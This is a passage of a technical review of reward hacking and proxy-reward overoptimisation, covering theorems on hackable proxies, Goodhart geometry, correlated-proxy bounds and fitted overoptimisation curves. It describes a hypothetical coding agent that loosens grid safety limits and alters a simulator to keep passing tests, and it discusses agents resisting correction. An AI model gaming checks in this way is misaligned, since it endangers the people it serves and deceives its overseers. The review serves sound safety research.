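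The designer should then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility from a little more of an attribute divided by the extra resources it uses. With logarithmic utility and a + b = 2, the sensitivity of a is 1/a and that of b is 1/b. At a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, these are 2 and 0.67, so a is the right proxy for now. As the agent increases a, utility rises from −0.29 to 0 at a = 1, where the sensitivities are equal and the designer should stop the agent. If the agent continues to a = 1.5, utility falls back to −0.29.

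For an efficient agent, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising a proxy made from the most sensitive attributes improves utility as long as the state stays close to the one in which the designer chose them. Repeatedly updating the proxy keeps improving utility until the largest sensitivities are equal. Combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible state. These guarantees assume smooth, diminishing returns. They also require the agent to change the world slowly relative to how often people inspect it, and not to interfere when people try to correct it. Greater capability makes both requirements harder to meet.

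### The right attributes with the wrong weights

A natural response is to list every attribute that matters. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) finds Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result insightful but too narrow, because their proxies ignore some attributes completely. A realistic proxy might depend on everything people care about, but in a simpler way than their real values do.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) analyse such proxies, assuming that the set of feasible attribute combinations is bounded and that the proxy, like the true utility, rises with every attribute. The agent then ends up on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling. There is a proxy of this kind whose maximum has a true utility of η or less exactly when the frontier contains a point with utility that low. In one of their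 examples, a restaurant trains an agent to care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that count both would still make it sacrifice satisfaction completely.

In the budget example, let the true utility again be ln a + ln b, but let the proxy be w ln a + (1 − w) ln b. The agent chooses a = 2w, which gives a true utility of ln(4w(1 − w)). Compared with equal weights, weights of 60 to 40 lower true utility by only 0.04, and weights of 90 to 10 lower it by 1.0. Weights of 99.5 to 0.5 give a = 1.99 and a true utility of −3.9, the same as before, even though the proxy now includes b. Leaving an attribute out is thus the extreme case of giving it too little weight, and with this utility, moderate errors in the weights reduce true utility only slightly.

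Cross and colleagues note that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist. Estimating how likely they are would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces. The obvious candidate is a distribution that favours simple functions, but simplicity depends on the language used to describe the functions, and changing the language can give a particular function almost any probability.

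### How many bits a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* addresses the second half of the claim without listing attributes. It derives a minimum for how much information about human preferences an objective must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. The designer fixes the objective in advance, and it is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them. The agent then learns the exact probability of each outcome under each policy and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

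The paper defines catastrophe using uninformed policies, which contain no information about either the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there. The contemporary value is the highest expected true reward of any uninformed policy. It is roughly the value of the world as it is, since an agent following such a policy changes very little.

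An uninformed reward function, such as an untrained reward model, likewise contains no information about the environment or the true reward. A superintelligent robot that maximised such a model's output would rearrange the world with great skill towards an arbitrary end. The primordial value is the highest expected true reward that a capable agent can produce by maximising an uninformed reward function. The paper assumes that this value is close to zero and far below the contemporary value, and defines performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two.

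The last ingredient is attainability. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment can bring the outcome about, averaged over the environments it might be in. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and let v be a baseline equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. If the agent's expected true reward is to reach V†, then Theorem 1 gives

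$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{v}+(1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-v}\right]$$

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward r* and the proxy r̂, which is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. Any fixed-length message from which one could construct the proxy must be at least this long. The bracket, which the paper calls the KL factor, is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V† and v. The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that the range of results the agent can achieve gives no information about the true reward.

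The paper explains the result through a special case. Every outcome is either safe, with reward 1, or unsafe, with reward 0. Each is safe with probability v and attainable with probability p, all independently. We can generate the attainable outcomes by assigning each outcome at random to one of 1/p groups and then picking one group. The agent will produce the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward, which we call the group's favourite.

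Because the designer doesn't know which group it will be, the proxy must have good favourites across the groups. If the proxy contained no information about the true reward, each favourite would be safe with probability v. Raising that probability to x takes at least as many bits as the divergence between coins with biases x and v. The groups' rewards are independent, so information about one group doesn't help with the others, and the bits needed for each group add up. The divergence is convex in x, so giving every group the same probability achieves an average of V† with the fewest bits. The total is then 1/p times the KL factor.

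### Putting numbers in

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01 and the most attainable outcome has an attainability of one in a million. The KL factor is then 2.33 bits, and the theorem requires about 2.3 million bits. That is under 300 kilobytes, roughly the size of a short novel in plain text.

In the special case, the lower bound is not far below what is needed. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 to the first 693,000 safe outcomes in some fixed order of all outcomes, and 0 to everything else. There is then an even chance that at least one of the rewarded outcomes is attainable, in which case the agent produces a safe outcome. On average one outcome in a hundred is safe, so marking each safe one takes about 8 bits, and the whole list takes about 700 kilobytes.

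With the threshold still at 0.5, the minimum for other inputs is:

| Baseline | KL factor | Attainability 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 bits | 29 bytes | 291 kilobytes | 291 megabytes |
| One in a million | 9.0 bits | 112 bytes | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| One in a billion | 13.9 bits | 174 bytes | 1.7 megabytes | 1.7 gigabytes |

Some of these amounts would be hard to supply through human feedback. A judgement about which of two outputs is better carries at most one bit, so 2.3 million bits would take at least 2.3 million judgements. Aouad and colleagues' experiments used at most 300,000. But language models also learn a great deal about human preferences from their training text, and a few gigabytes is little compared with the amount they train on. The paper's conclusion that a safe objective needs a "prohibitively large" amount of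 information therefore depends on how small the two inputs are, which the theorem doesn't establish.

The paper gives reasons to expect much larger numbers. It describes a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. An outcome is the full record of the requests, incoming data and logs that the agent will observe. Specifying one record might take terabytes. Any given record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer would need a contingency plan with millions or billions of alternatives, which would take millions or billions of terabytes.

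The terabyte figure is the weaker part of this estimate. The KL factor depends on how many bits it takes to pick out some safe outcome, which may be far fewer than it takes to describe one completely. The baseline probability enters only through a logarithm, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion for the KL factor to reach a terabyte. If an arbitrary goal has at least a one-in-a-billion chance of turning out well, the KL factor is at most 14 bits. The agent already knows which records its environment can generate, so the designer shouldn't have to specify that. Terabytes would make sense if outcomes were random strings, since almost all random strings are noise.

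### Which outcomes count as different

Very low attainability occurs much more easily. Suppose the grid's log records thirty fair coin tosses that nobody can influence. The attainability of any exact log is then below one in a billion, and with a baseline of 0.01 the theorem requires over two billion bits. This requirement comes from treating the rewards of two logs as independent even when the logs differ only in a coin toss whose outcome nobody cares about.

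Theorem 2 allows for this kind of generalisation. It divides the outcomes into known cells, with the same reward for every outcome in a cell and independent rewards for different cells. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the attainability of the most attainable cell. If logs that differ only in the coin tosses belong to the same cell, the tosses no longer add anything to the bound.

The paper argues that generalisation probably won't help much in practice. It considers environments without randomness and assumes that the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. A cell is then no easier to reach than any one of its members. The coins are a counterexample if we treat the way they will land as a fixed but unknown feature of the environment. Exactly one of the billion or so versions of the log is then possible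 in any one environment, so each version is almost never attainable, but the agent can always reach the cell.

Many practical aims seem to resemble the coins in this respect. Countless logs would satisfy somebody who wants an energy grid to run well, and in most environments a capable agent could reach some of them. If the most attainable cell has an attainability of one in a hundred, the bound with a baseline of 0.01 falls to 29 bytes. The theorem would then no longer give any reason for pessimism, though 29 bytes still might not be enough.

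On the other hand, the outcomes in a cell must be alike in everything people care about, and outcomes with no outages are not. In the paper's example, the designer rewards the coding agent for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits and then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. A designer who foresaw this could rule it out, but the paper raises the concern that there are too many other such tricks to foresee. The number of bits a safe objective needs therefore depends on how finely human values divide the outcomes an agent could reach. The paper leaves more realistic forms of generalisation to future work.

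### A little optimisation

Theorem 3, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, concerns a weaker agent. The agent starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and, as in RLHF, incurs a KL penalty for moving away from it. The optimisation pressure λ is the inverse of the penalty's weight β. For any limit on the number of bits, however small, there is a proxy within the limit and a positive λ for which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The theorem requires only that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

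The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus a lot of independent noise. With enough noise, the proxy contains arbitrarily little information about the true reward. At λ = 0, true value rises with λ at a rate equal to that small multiple times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a small amount of pressure increases true value.

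According to the paper's summary, constraining capabilities "the right amount" yields valuable outcomes. The theorem establishes something weaker, because the improvement may be tiny and the theorem provides no way to find the right λ.

### The remaining assumptions

The most direct criticism of the framework so far seems to come from the three researchers who built it. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) write that they no longer want to define catastrophe by what a capable agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. Whether that outcome is catastrophic depends on facts about the environment that are far from obvious, so the definition shouldn't assume it is.

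Their new definition measures an agent's performance against two values. The baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is what they get, on average, from a course of events that is independent of their preferences and has the simplest possible probability distribution, such as one that draws every state at random. Performance is catastrophic to degree η if it falls short of the baseline value by at least a fraction η of the difference between the two values. In a small grid-world example from Marklund and colleagues, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is zero, so performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree one half. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the good state that people have already created, and the rest from improvements they would go on to make.

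Theorem 1 probably still holds after this change, because under its assumptions every outcome chosen without information about the true reward has the same expected reward. In less symmetrical settings, the claim that arbitrary goals lead to ruin now needs a separate argument.

The same follow-up questions the assumption that what the agent can achieve is unrelated to what people want. Marklund and colleagues give three reasons why the world's present course is related to people's preferences: people have already shaped the world to suit themselves, they continue to do so, and evolution has fitted their preferences to their surroundings. For example, people need oxygen and live on a planet that has it. Theorem 1 can accommodate some of this, since an uninformed policy may do well by leaving a good world alone. But outcomes with farms and hospitals are also easier to reach from a world that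 is already full of them, which makes the attainable outcomes better than average. How much of the bound would hold under such a correlation is an open question.

The results also depend on the objective scoring outcomes. In the paper's setting an uninformed policy is safe, so a designer who can directly restrict what the agent does can keep the contemporary value without conveying any information about preferences. Training an agent to imitate human actions is one way of scoring behaviour directly, but such an agent may never do things people don't know how to do, such as curing a disease that people have been unable to cure. The abstract extends the results to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines". That may be true of the objectives, but it doesn't follow that the results apply to the trained systems. As the conclusion notes, developers often stop training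 early and then freeze the model, which doesn't explicitly maximise anything once it is in use. The paper leaves open whether the model might still behave as if it did.

The result probably depends most on the assumption that the objective is fixed in advance. In the special case, the factor of a million appears because the designer has to prepare for a million groups of outcomes, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. If the designer could wait to learn which one, the minimum would fall from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. The paper suggests letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of, accept feedback as it works and learn people's wishes from its surroundings. This is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy and has the same weakness, because it works only if people can recognise a bad outcome before it is irreversible and the agent then lets them change its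 objective.

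## Whether a proxy reward can be safe to optimise at all

The objectives in the last section did damage because they left something out or gave it far too little weight. Even a proxy that ranks behaviours almost exactly as the true reward does may not be safe. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a strict definition of safety and proves that almost no proxy meets it. But a proxy that fails this definition can still lead an agent to the best policy available, so later work has asked how far the true reward can fall and when to stop optimising.

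Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if switching from some policy to another raises one reward and lowers the other. A proxy is therefore unhackable if it is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same score, or equivalent to the true reward, meaning that it ranks all policies in the same order. The remaining question is whether any other proxy is unhackable.

Some proxy rewards are safe to optimise if the agent never acts at random. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen, and its owner values the three rooms equally. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores one set of clean rooms above another that the owner prefers. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

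### A disagreement about a coin flip

Suppose that three options have true rewards of 3, 2 and 0 and proxy rewards of 3, 1 and 0. Both rewards rank the options in the same order. If the agent flips a fair coin to choose between the first option and the third, it gets 1.5 on average under either reward. The second option is worth 1 under the proxy and 2 under the true reward, so the coin flip is better than the second option under the proxy but worse under the true reward, which makes the pair of rewards hackable. The same disagreement arises whenever the chance of the first option is between one third and two thirds.

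When policies can be random, the distances between the options' rewards matter as well as their order. The true reward puts the second option two thirds of the way from the worst to the best, but the proxy puts it one third of the way. To rank every gamble as the true reward does, the proxy would also have to put it at two thirds, as rewards of 6, 4 and 0 do. The robot's first proxy also fails once the robot can choose at random. Switching from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic with a probability of one half raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5.

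### From one choice to many

The same reasoning works for an agent that makes a long series of choices, because its expected reward is linear in how often it visits each state and takes each action there. If a delivery robot makes five deliveries worth 2 each and three trips to the charger that cost 1 each, its total is 5 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 7. In general,

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where R(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s and F^π(s,a) is the expected number of times policy π takes that action there, with later visits discounted. The policy affects only the visit counts and the choice of reward affects only the weights.

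Both rewards are linear in a policy's visit counts. For a policy that gives every action some chance, the visit counts that earn the same true reward therefore form a flat slice, and those that earn the same proxy reward form another. If the slices cross, they divide the nearby visit counts into four wedges, and in two of these one reward is higher than under the original policy while the other is lower. An unhackable proxy must therefore have the same slices as the true reward and rise in the same direction across them, which makes it equivalent to the true reward.

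This argument requires that the agent can reach every wedge. That is obvious for a single choice but not for a series, because an agent that looks only at its present state can't remember an earlier coin flip. In a hallway, an agent that flips once between "always left" and "always right" ends up at one end, whereas an agent that flips at every step wanders back and forth. Skalse and colleagues proved that small changes in action probabilities can still shift the visit counts in every direction the environment allows. Over all random policies, therefore, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is trivial or the two are equivalent.

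The theorem still holds if we consider only policies within any fixed margin of the best, or only those that choose one action in each state with a probability of, say, 99 per cent. In the three-option example, compare two policies that nearly always take the first option. One takes the second option two per cent of the time and loses 0.02 of true reward and 0.04 of proxy reward. The other takes the third option one per cent of the time and loses 0.03 of each. The policy that sometimes takes the second option is therefore better under the true reward but worse under the proxy.

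For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues proved that any true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. If we gradually change the true reward into its negative, two policies must tie before their order reverses, and the reward at the first tie is the required proxy. With the three options and no coin flips, for example, lowering the second option's reward to 0 gives a proxy of 3, 0 and 0, which ties two options but reverses none. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects the theorem by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a reward that distinguishes them either ranks them as the true reward does or reverses that ranking. The finite case gives little reassurance about language models, which choose their words at random from probabilities that training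 can adjust very finely.

### How large a disagreement can be

The impossibility theorem doesn't show that an agent will find any of these disagreements, or that they matter. Skalse and colleagues note that their definition treats the two rewards symmetrically, so it counts a policy with a low proxy reward and a very high true reward as evidence of hackability. An example would be a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely and would not be a problem. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", but also that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The second statement follows only if "safely" means that no change that raises the proxy could lower the true reward, even slightly.

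A graded definition is more informative. Suppose the proxy is never wrong by more than c at any step, and the discount factor is γ, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. A policy's true and proxy values then differ by at most c/(1 − γ), and the true and proxy gaps between two policies differ by at most twice that. If one policy is better than another by more than ε under the true reward but worse by more than ε under the proxy, the two gaps differ by more than 2ε, so ε must be less than c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, errors of at most 0.01 per step, and total rewards ranging from 0 to 100, no such reversal can exceed 1.

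Errors in an agent's predictions can be much worse than errors in its reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a version of the hackability theorem for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, and then derives a graded bound. If δ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces at any step, and H is the effective horizon, the largest possible reversal is

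$$\varepsilon=\frac{\delta H(H-1)}{1+\delta(H-1)}$$

For small errors, the size of the possible reversals grows with the square of the horizon. At a horizon of 100 steps, misplacing 1 per cent of the probability allows reversals of about 50 out of 100. Keeping them below 1 requires an error of about 0.01 per cent.

These bounds assume a limit on the error everywhere, but developers can usually measure only its average over some data. Suppose a reward model is exact except in one state, where its error is 1,000, and the data include that state once in a million steps. The average error is 0.001, yet a policy that stays in that state gets the full error at every step. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an error-regret mismatch. They prove that a sufficiently low average error guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed error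 some data distributions allow a bad one. They also find that similar problems persist with the penalties that RLHF uses to keep a policy near its starting point.

### How training turns away from the true reward

Whether training on a proxy lowers the true reward also depends on the route it takes through the possible policies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes this route geometrically. The achievable visit counts form a polytope, a flat-faced solid in many dimensions, whose corners come from policies that never act at random. Training resembles climbing in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. While the path stays inside the polytope, it runs straight in that direction, and the true reward also rises if its own direction is less than 90 degrees away. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the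 new direction may lower the true reward.

With three options and a single choice, the polytope is a triangle. An agent that starts by choosing at random and climbs the proxy 3, 1, 0 first reaches the edge where the third option has no chance, and then slides along that edge to the first option. The table compares two possible true rewards:

| Stage | Chances of the three options | Proxy (3, 1, 0) | True reward if (3, 2, 0) | True reward if (2, 3, 0) |
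|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Edge | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 2.50 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| End | 1, 0, 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

The proxy and true reward from the coin-flip example are a hackable pair, but optimising the proxy all the way still leads to the best option. With the other true reward, the last part of the route does harm. The two cases differ in the angle between the proxy and the true reward, measured after subtracting each reward's average because adding a constant changes nothing. The angle is 22 degrees for the first true reward and 60 degrees for the second. Moving along this edge does harm only if the angle is more than 41 degrees.

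In larger problems the path hits one face after another. Karwowski and colleagues prove that each segment gains no more proxy reward per unit of distance than the one before. The path therefore points less and less in the proxy's direction, and more of the rewards that resemble the proxy would decrease along it. This explains why harm becomes more likely as optimisation pressure grows, and why it is rarer when the proxy is closer to the true reward.

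Karwowski and colleagues looked for falls in the true reward in four kinds of small environment: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent can slip over, randomly generated environments of up to 512 states, and branching trees. For each environment they drew two random rewards, treated one as the truth and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make ten proxies. They then trained policies at a range of optimisation pressures. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the true reward ended below an earlier peak. The falls were milder for short-sighted agents. They call the effect pervasive, though about four cases in five showed no fall. The figure depends on how they sampled the rewards and environments, and developers' proxies are not random mixtures.

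### Stopping early

A designer who knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ can use the geometry to decide when to stop. Before each part of the path, the designer divides that part's slope, the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, by the steepest slope possible. The agent should stop if this ratio is below sin θ, because some reward within an angle θ of the proxy would fall along that part. If the ratio is higher, no such reward can fall there. When the slope never increases along the path, stopping by this rule also gives the policy on the path with the best worst-case true reward.

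In the triangle, the slope along the edge is 65 per cent of the steepest slope. A designer who knows only that the angle is at most 60 degrees must stop at the edge, because 0.65 is less than 0.87, the sine of 60 degrees. Stopping avoids a loss of 0.25 if the true reward is 2, 3, 0, but forgoes a gain of 0.25 if it is 3, 2, 0, and the designer can't tell which is correct.

In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but the average amount of true reward forgone ranged from about 10 per cent in the random environments to 44 per cent in those with a cliff. Losses varied widely. In the random environments the median was only about 0.1 per cent, while in a quarter of the cliff cases the loss was over 71 per cent. The loss was usually smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. If the designer's bound on the angle is too low, the rule may give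 no protection. The exact path is also impractical to compute in large environments, so even these experiments used approximations. For language models, developers more often limit the KL divergence from the starting model.

### Doing no worse than a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that Skalse and colleagues' definition is too restrictive to be useful. They point out that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective in some familiar range of behaviour. They therefore start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the states and actions this policy visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy.

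In their traffic simulation, for example, the true objective is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, journeys are shorter when average speed is higher. But self-driving cars trained on the proxy learn to block the slip roads, so motorway traffic moves quickly while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

By this definition, neither version of the triangle involves hacking if the base policy chooses at random. Even when the true rewards are 2, 3 and 0, the agent ends with a true reward of 2, compared with an average of 1.67 under the base policy. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.5 for these true rewards and 0.93 for the other version.

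Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement over the base policy. Let G be the gain in proxy reward, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the new policy's visits and the base policy's. It is the squared proportional change in how often the agent takes each action in each state, averaged over the base policy's visits.

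The bound follows from splitting the proxy into r times the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder with variance 1 − r². Changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward. The guarantee fails if the new policy visits states that the base policy never visits, because the correlation contains no information about them.

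In the triangle with a correlation of 0.5, the bound guarantees that full optimisation raises the true reward by at least 0.28, and the actual rise is 0.33. The early-stopping rule would have stopped this agent at the edge because it guards against any fall in the true reward along the way. Laidlaw and colleagues only try to avoid ending with a lower true reward than at the start.

The bound suggests maximising the proxy minus a penalty on the chi-squared divergence of visits, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared this with the usual KL penalty on actions. Besides traffic, they used simulations of pandemic policy and insulin dosing, a language model with a larger reward model as the truth, and a toy problem in which a robot waters tomatoes. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising it without a penalty led to hacking. The table gives the median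 true reward:

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | (not done) |
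| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Insulin dosing shows why visits matter. The proxy includes the cost of insulin, so the agent learns to give slightly less each time. Its actions stay close to the base policy's, but the small reductions add up and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalising changes in visits is equivalent to penalising changes in actions, so the methods differ only in which divergence they use, and the advantage in the table is small.

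The table shows each method at its best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. As Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out, a developer who lacks the true reward cannot do this. Their own method finds the worst true reward consistent with the correlation and trains the agent against it. This gives a tighter bound:

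$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;rG-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-G^2}$$

For the triangle it gives a rise of exactly 0.33, so 2, 3, 0 is the worst case. Both bounds become positive when G exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²), so the tighter one guarantees larger improvements but doesn't show that any more policies are safe. In experiments on the same five problems, Liu and colleagues obtained better worst-case rewards than the earlier method, with competitive true rewards.

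They also found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited states the base policy never did, because the network that estimates the divergence had not trained long enough. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits.

Both methods still need a value for the correlation, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose one. They tried several values for each environment and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. A developer could instead estimate the correlation by asking experts to judge a sample of the base policy's behaviour. But a small sample, like the audit of test scores in the hiring example, can easily miss rare, wild errors, and the estimate will then be too high.

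## Curves of reward-model overoptimisation

The theorems so far show that pressure on a flawed proxy can lower the true reward, but they don't give the amount of pressure at which this happens for a particular reward model. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI made the first careful attempt to measure this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports how the true objective changed as they optimised language models against reward models of many sizes, and fits short formulas to the curves. Others have since fitted the same formulas to results from different training methods, derived parts of them from theory, and found cases in which such a curve keeps rising even though the answers aren't getting better.

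### A reward model in place of people

Collecting new human ratings at every level of optimisation pressure would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

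The policy was usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that had learned to follow instructions from human demonstrations. The team optimised it by best-of-n sampling, with up to 60,000 answers to a prompt, or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to raise the proxy score. Most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. The gold model then scored the results on a scale where the starting policy averages zero.

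One of the paper's prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-n chose these answers:

| Answers drawn | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
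| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score for a single prompt jumps about like this. Averaged over many prompts, it rises smoothly and then falls.

### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root is natural because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For example, sliding a bell curve of width σ sideways by a distance x produces a divergence of x²/2σ², so the distance is proportional to the square root. The formulas that fitted best were

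$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where R is the average gold score. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and take different values for the two methods. Loosely, α describes the improvement and β the force that eventually reverses it.

Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β). (α/(2β) is the distance at the peak, though the caption to one of the paper's charts gives it as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with height β times that distance.

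If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 answers.

| Answers drawn | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.249 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.250 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

This curve is very flat near its peak. A developer who stopped at 100 answers would get 94 per cent of the peak score for a fourteenth of the computation. The score would return to zero only at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion answers.

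The reinforcement-learning peak is harder to locate because it depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1, the peak is at about 7 nats if β is 0.5, 20 nats if β is 0.4 and 106 nats if β is 0.3. A small error in the fitted β could therefore lead a developer to badly misjudge the stopping point.

Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying them on their data, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. But they chose the best-of-n formula when their data went only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it accurately predicted the new scores when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. With the coefficients in the table, the earlier data would have ended just before the peak, so the formula would have had to predict a decline that those data did not show. They tested the reinforcement-learning formula less severely, by fitting it to the early part of existing curves and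 extrapolating to the rest.

The coefficients also changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed and β fell as the proxy grew. Developers could therefore use small reward models to estimate how much optimisation pressure a larger one would withstand. The number of comparisons had a less regular effect. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to it.

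### What the measurements exposed

If a proxy score is true value plus independent bell-shaped noise, expected true value always rises with the score. The gold scores fell, so this model cannot be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues suggest that such noise explains why the proxy and gold scores start with different slopes. They attribute most of the β term to the reward model's failures on answers unlike those it was trained on. This explanation is plausible and fits the steady fall in β as proxies grew, but the fitted coefficients don't establish that the two effects have separate causes.

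*Chasing the Tail* (2025) supports the idea that a curve turns down because the proxy misgrades the best answers. It assumes true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and considers proxies that misgrade different parts of that range. When the proxy misgrades the best answers, the policy's win rate looks acceptable at small KL divergences but collapses at larger ones. When the proxy ranks the best tenth correctly and misgrades everything else, the win rate comes close to the optimum at moderate divergences.

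Gao and colleagues also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between methods. For the same divergence, reinforcement learning produced less improvement and less overoptimisation than best-of-n. Best-of-n only selects among answers the starting model already gives, and its divergence grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the last, and the divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. When they compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the gold scores were much closer, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak gold score.

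KL divergence includes changes that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose the starting model opens one answer in a million with "Dear friend". A policy that always opens this way, and otherwise answers as the starting model would after those words, has a divergence of 13.8 nats. That is more than the divergence from taking the best of a million answers, yet the new policy may be no more or less helpful than the old one. Reward can also change a lot while the divergence stays very small, as Kwa and colleagues' theorem illustrates.

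In Gao and colleagues' RLHF runs, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence from the initial policy, but did not measurably raise the gold score. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

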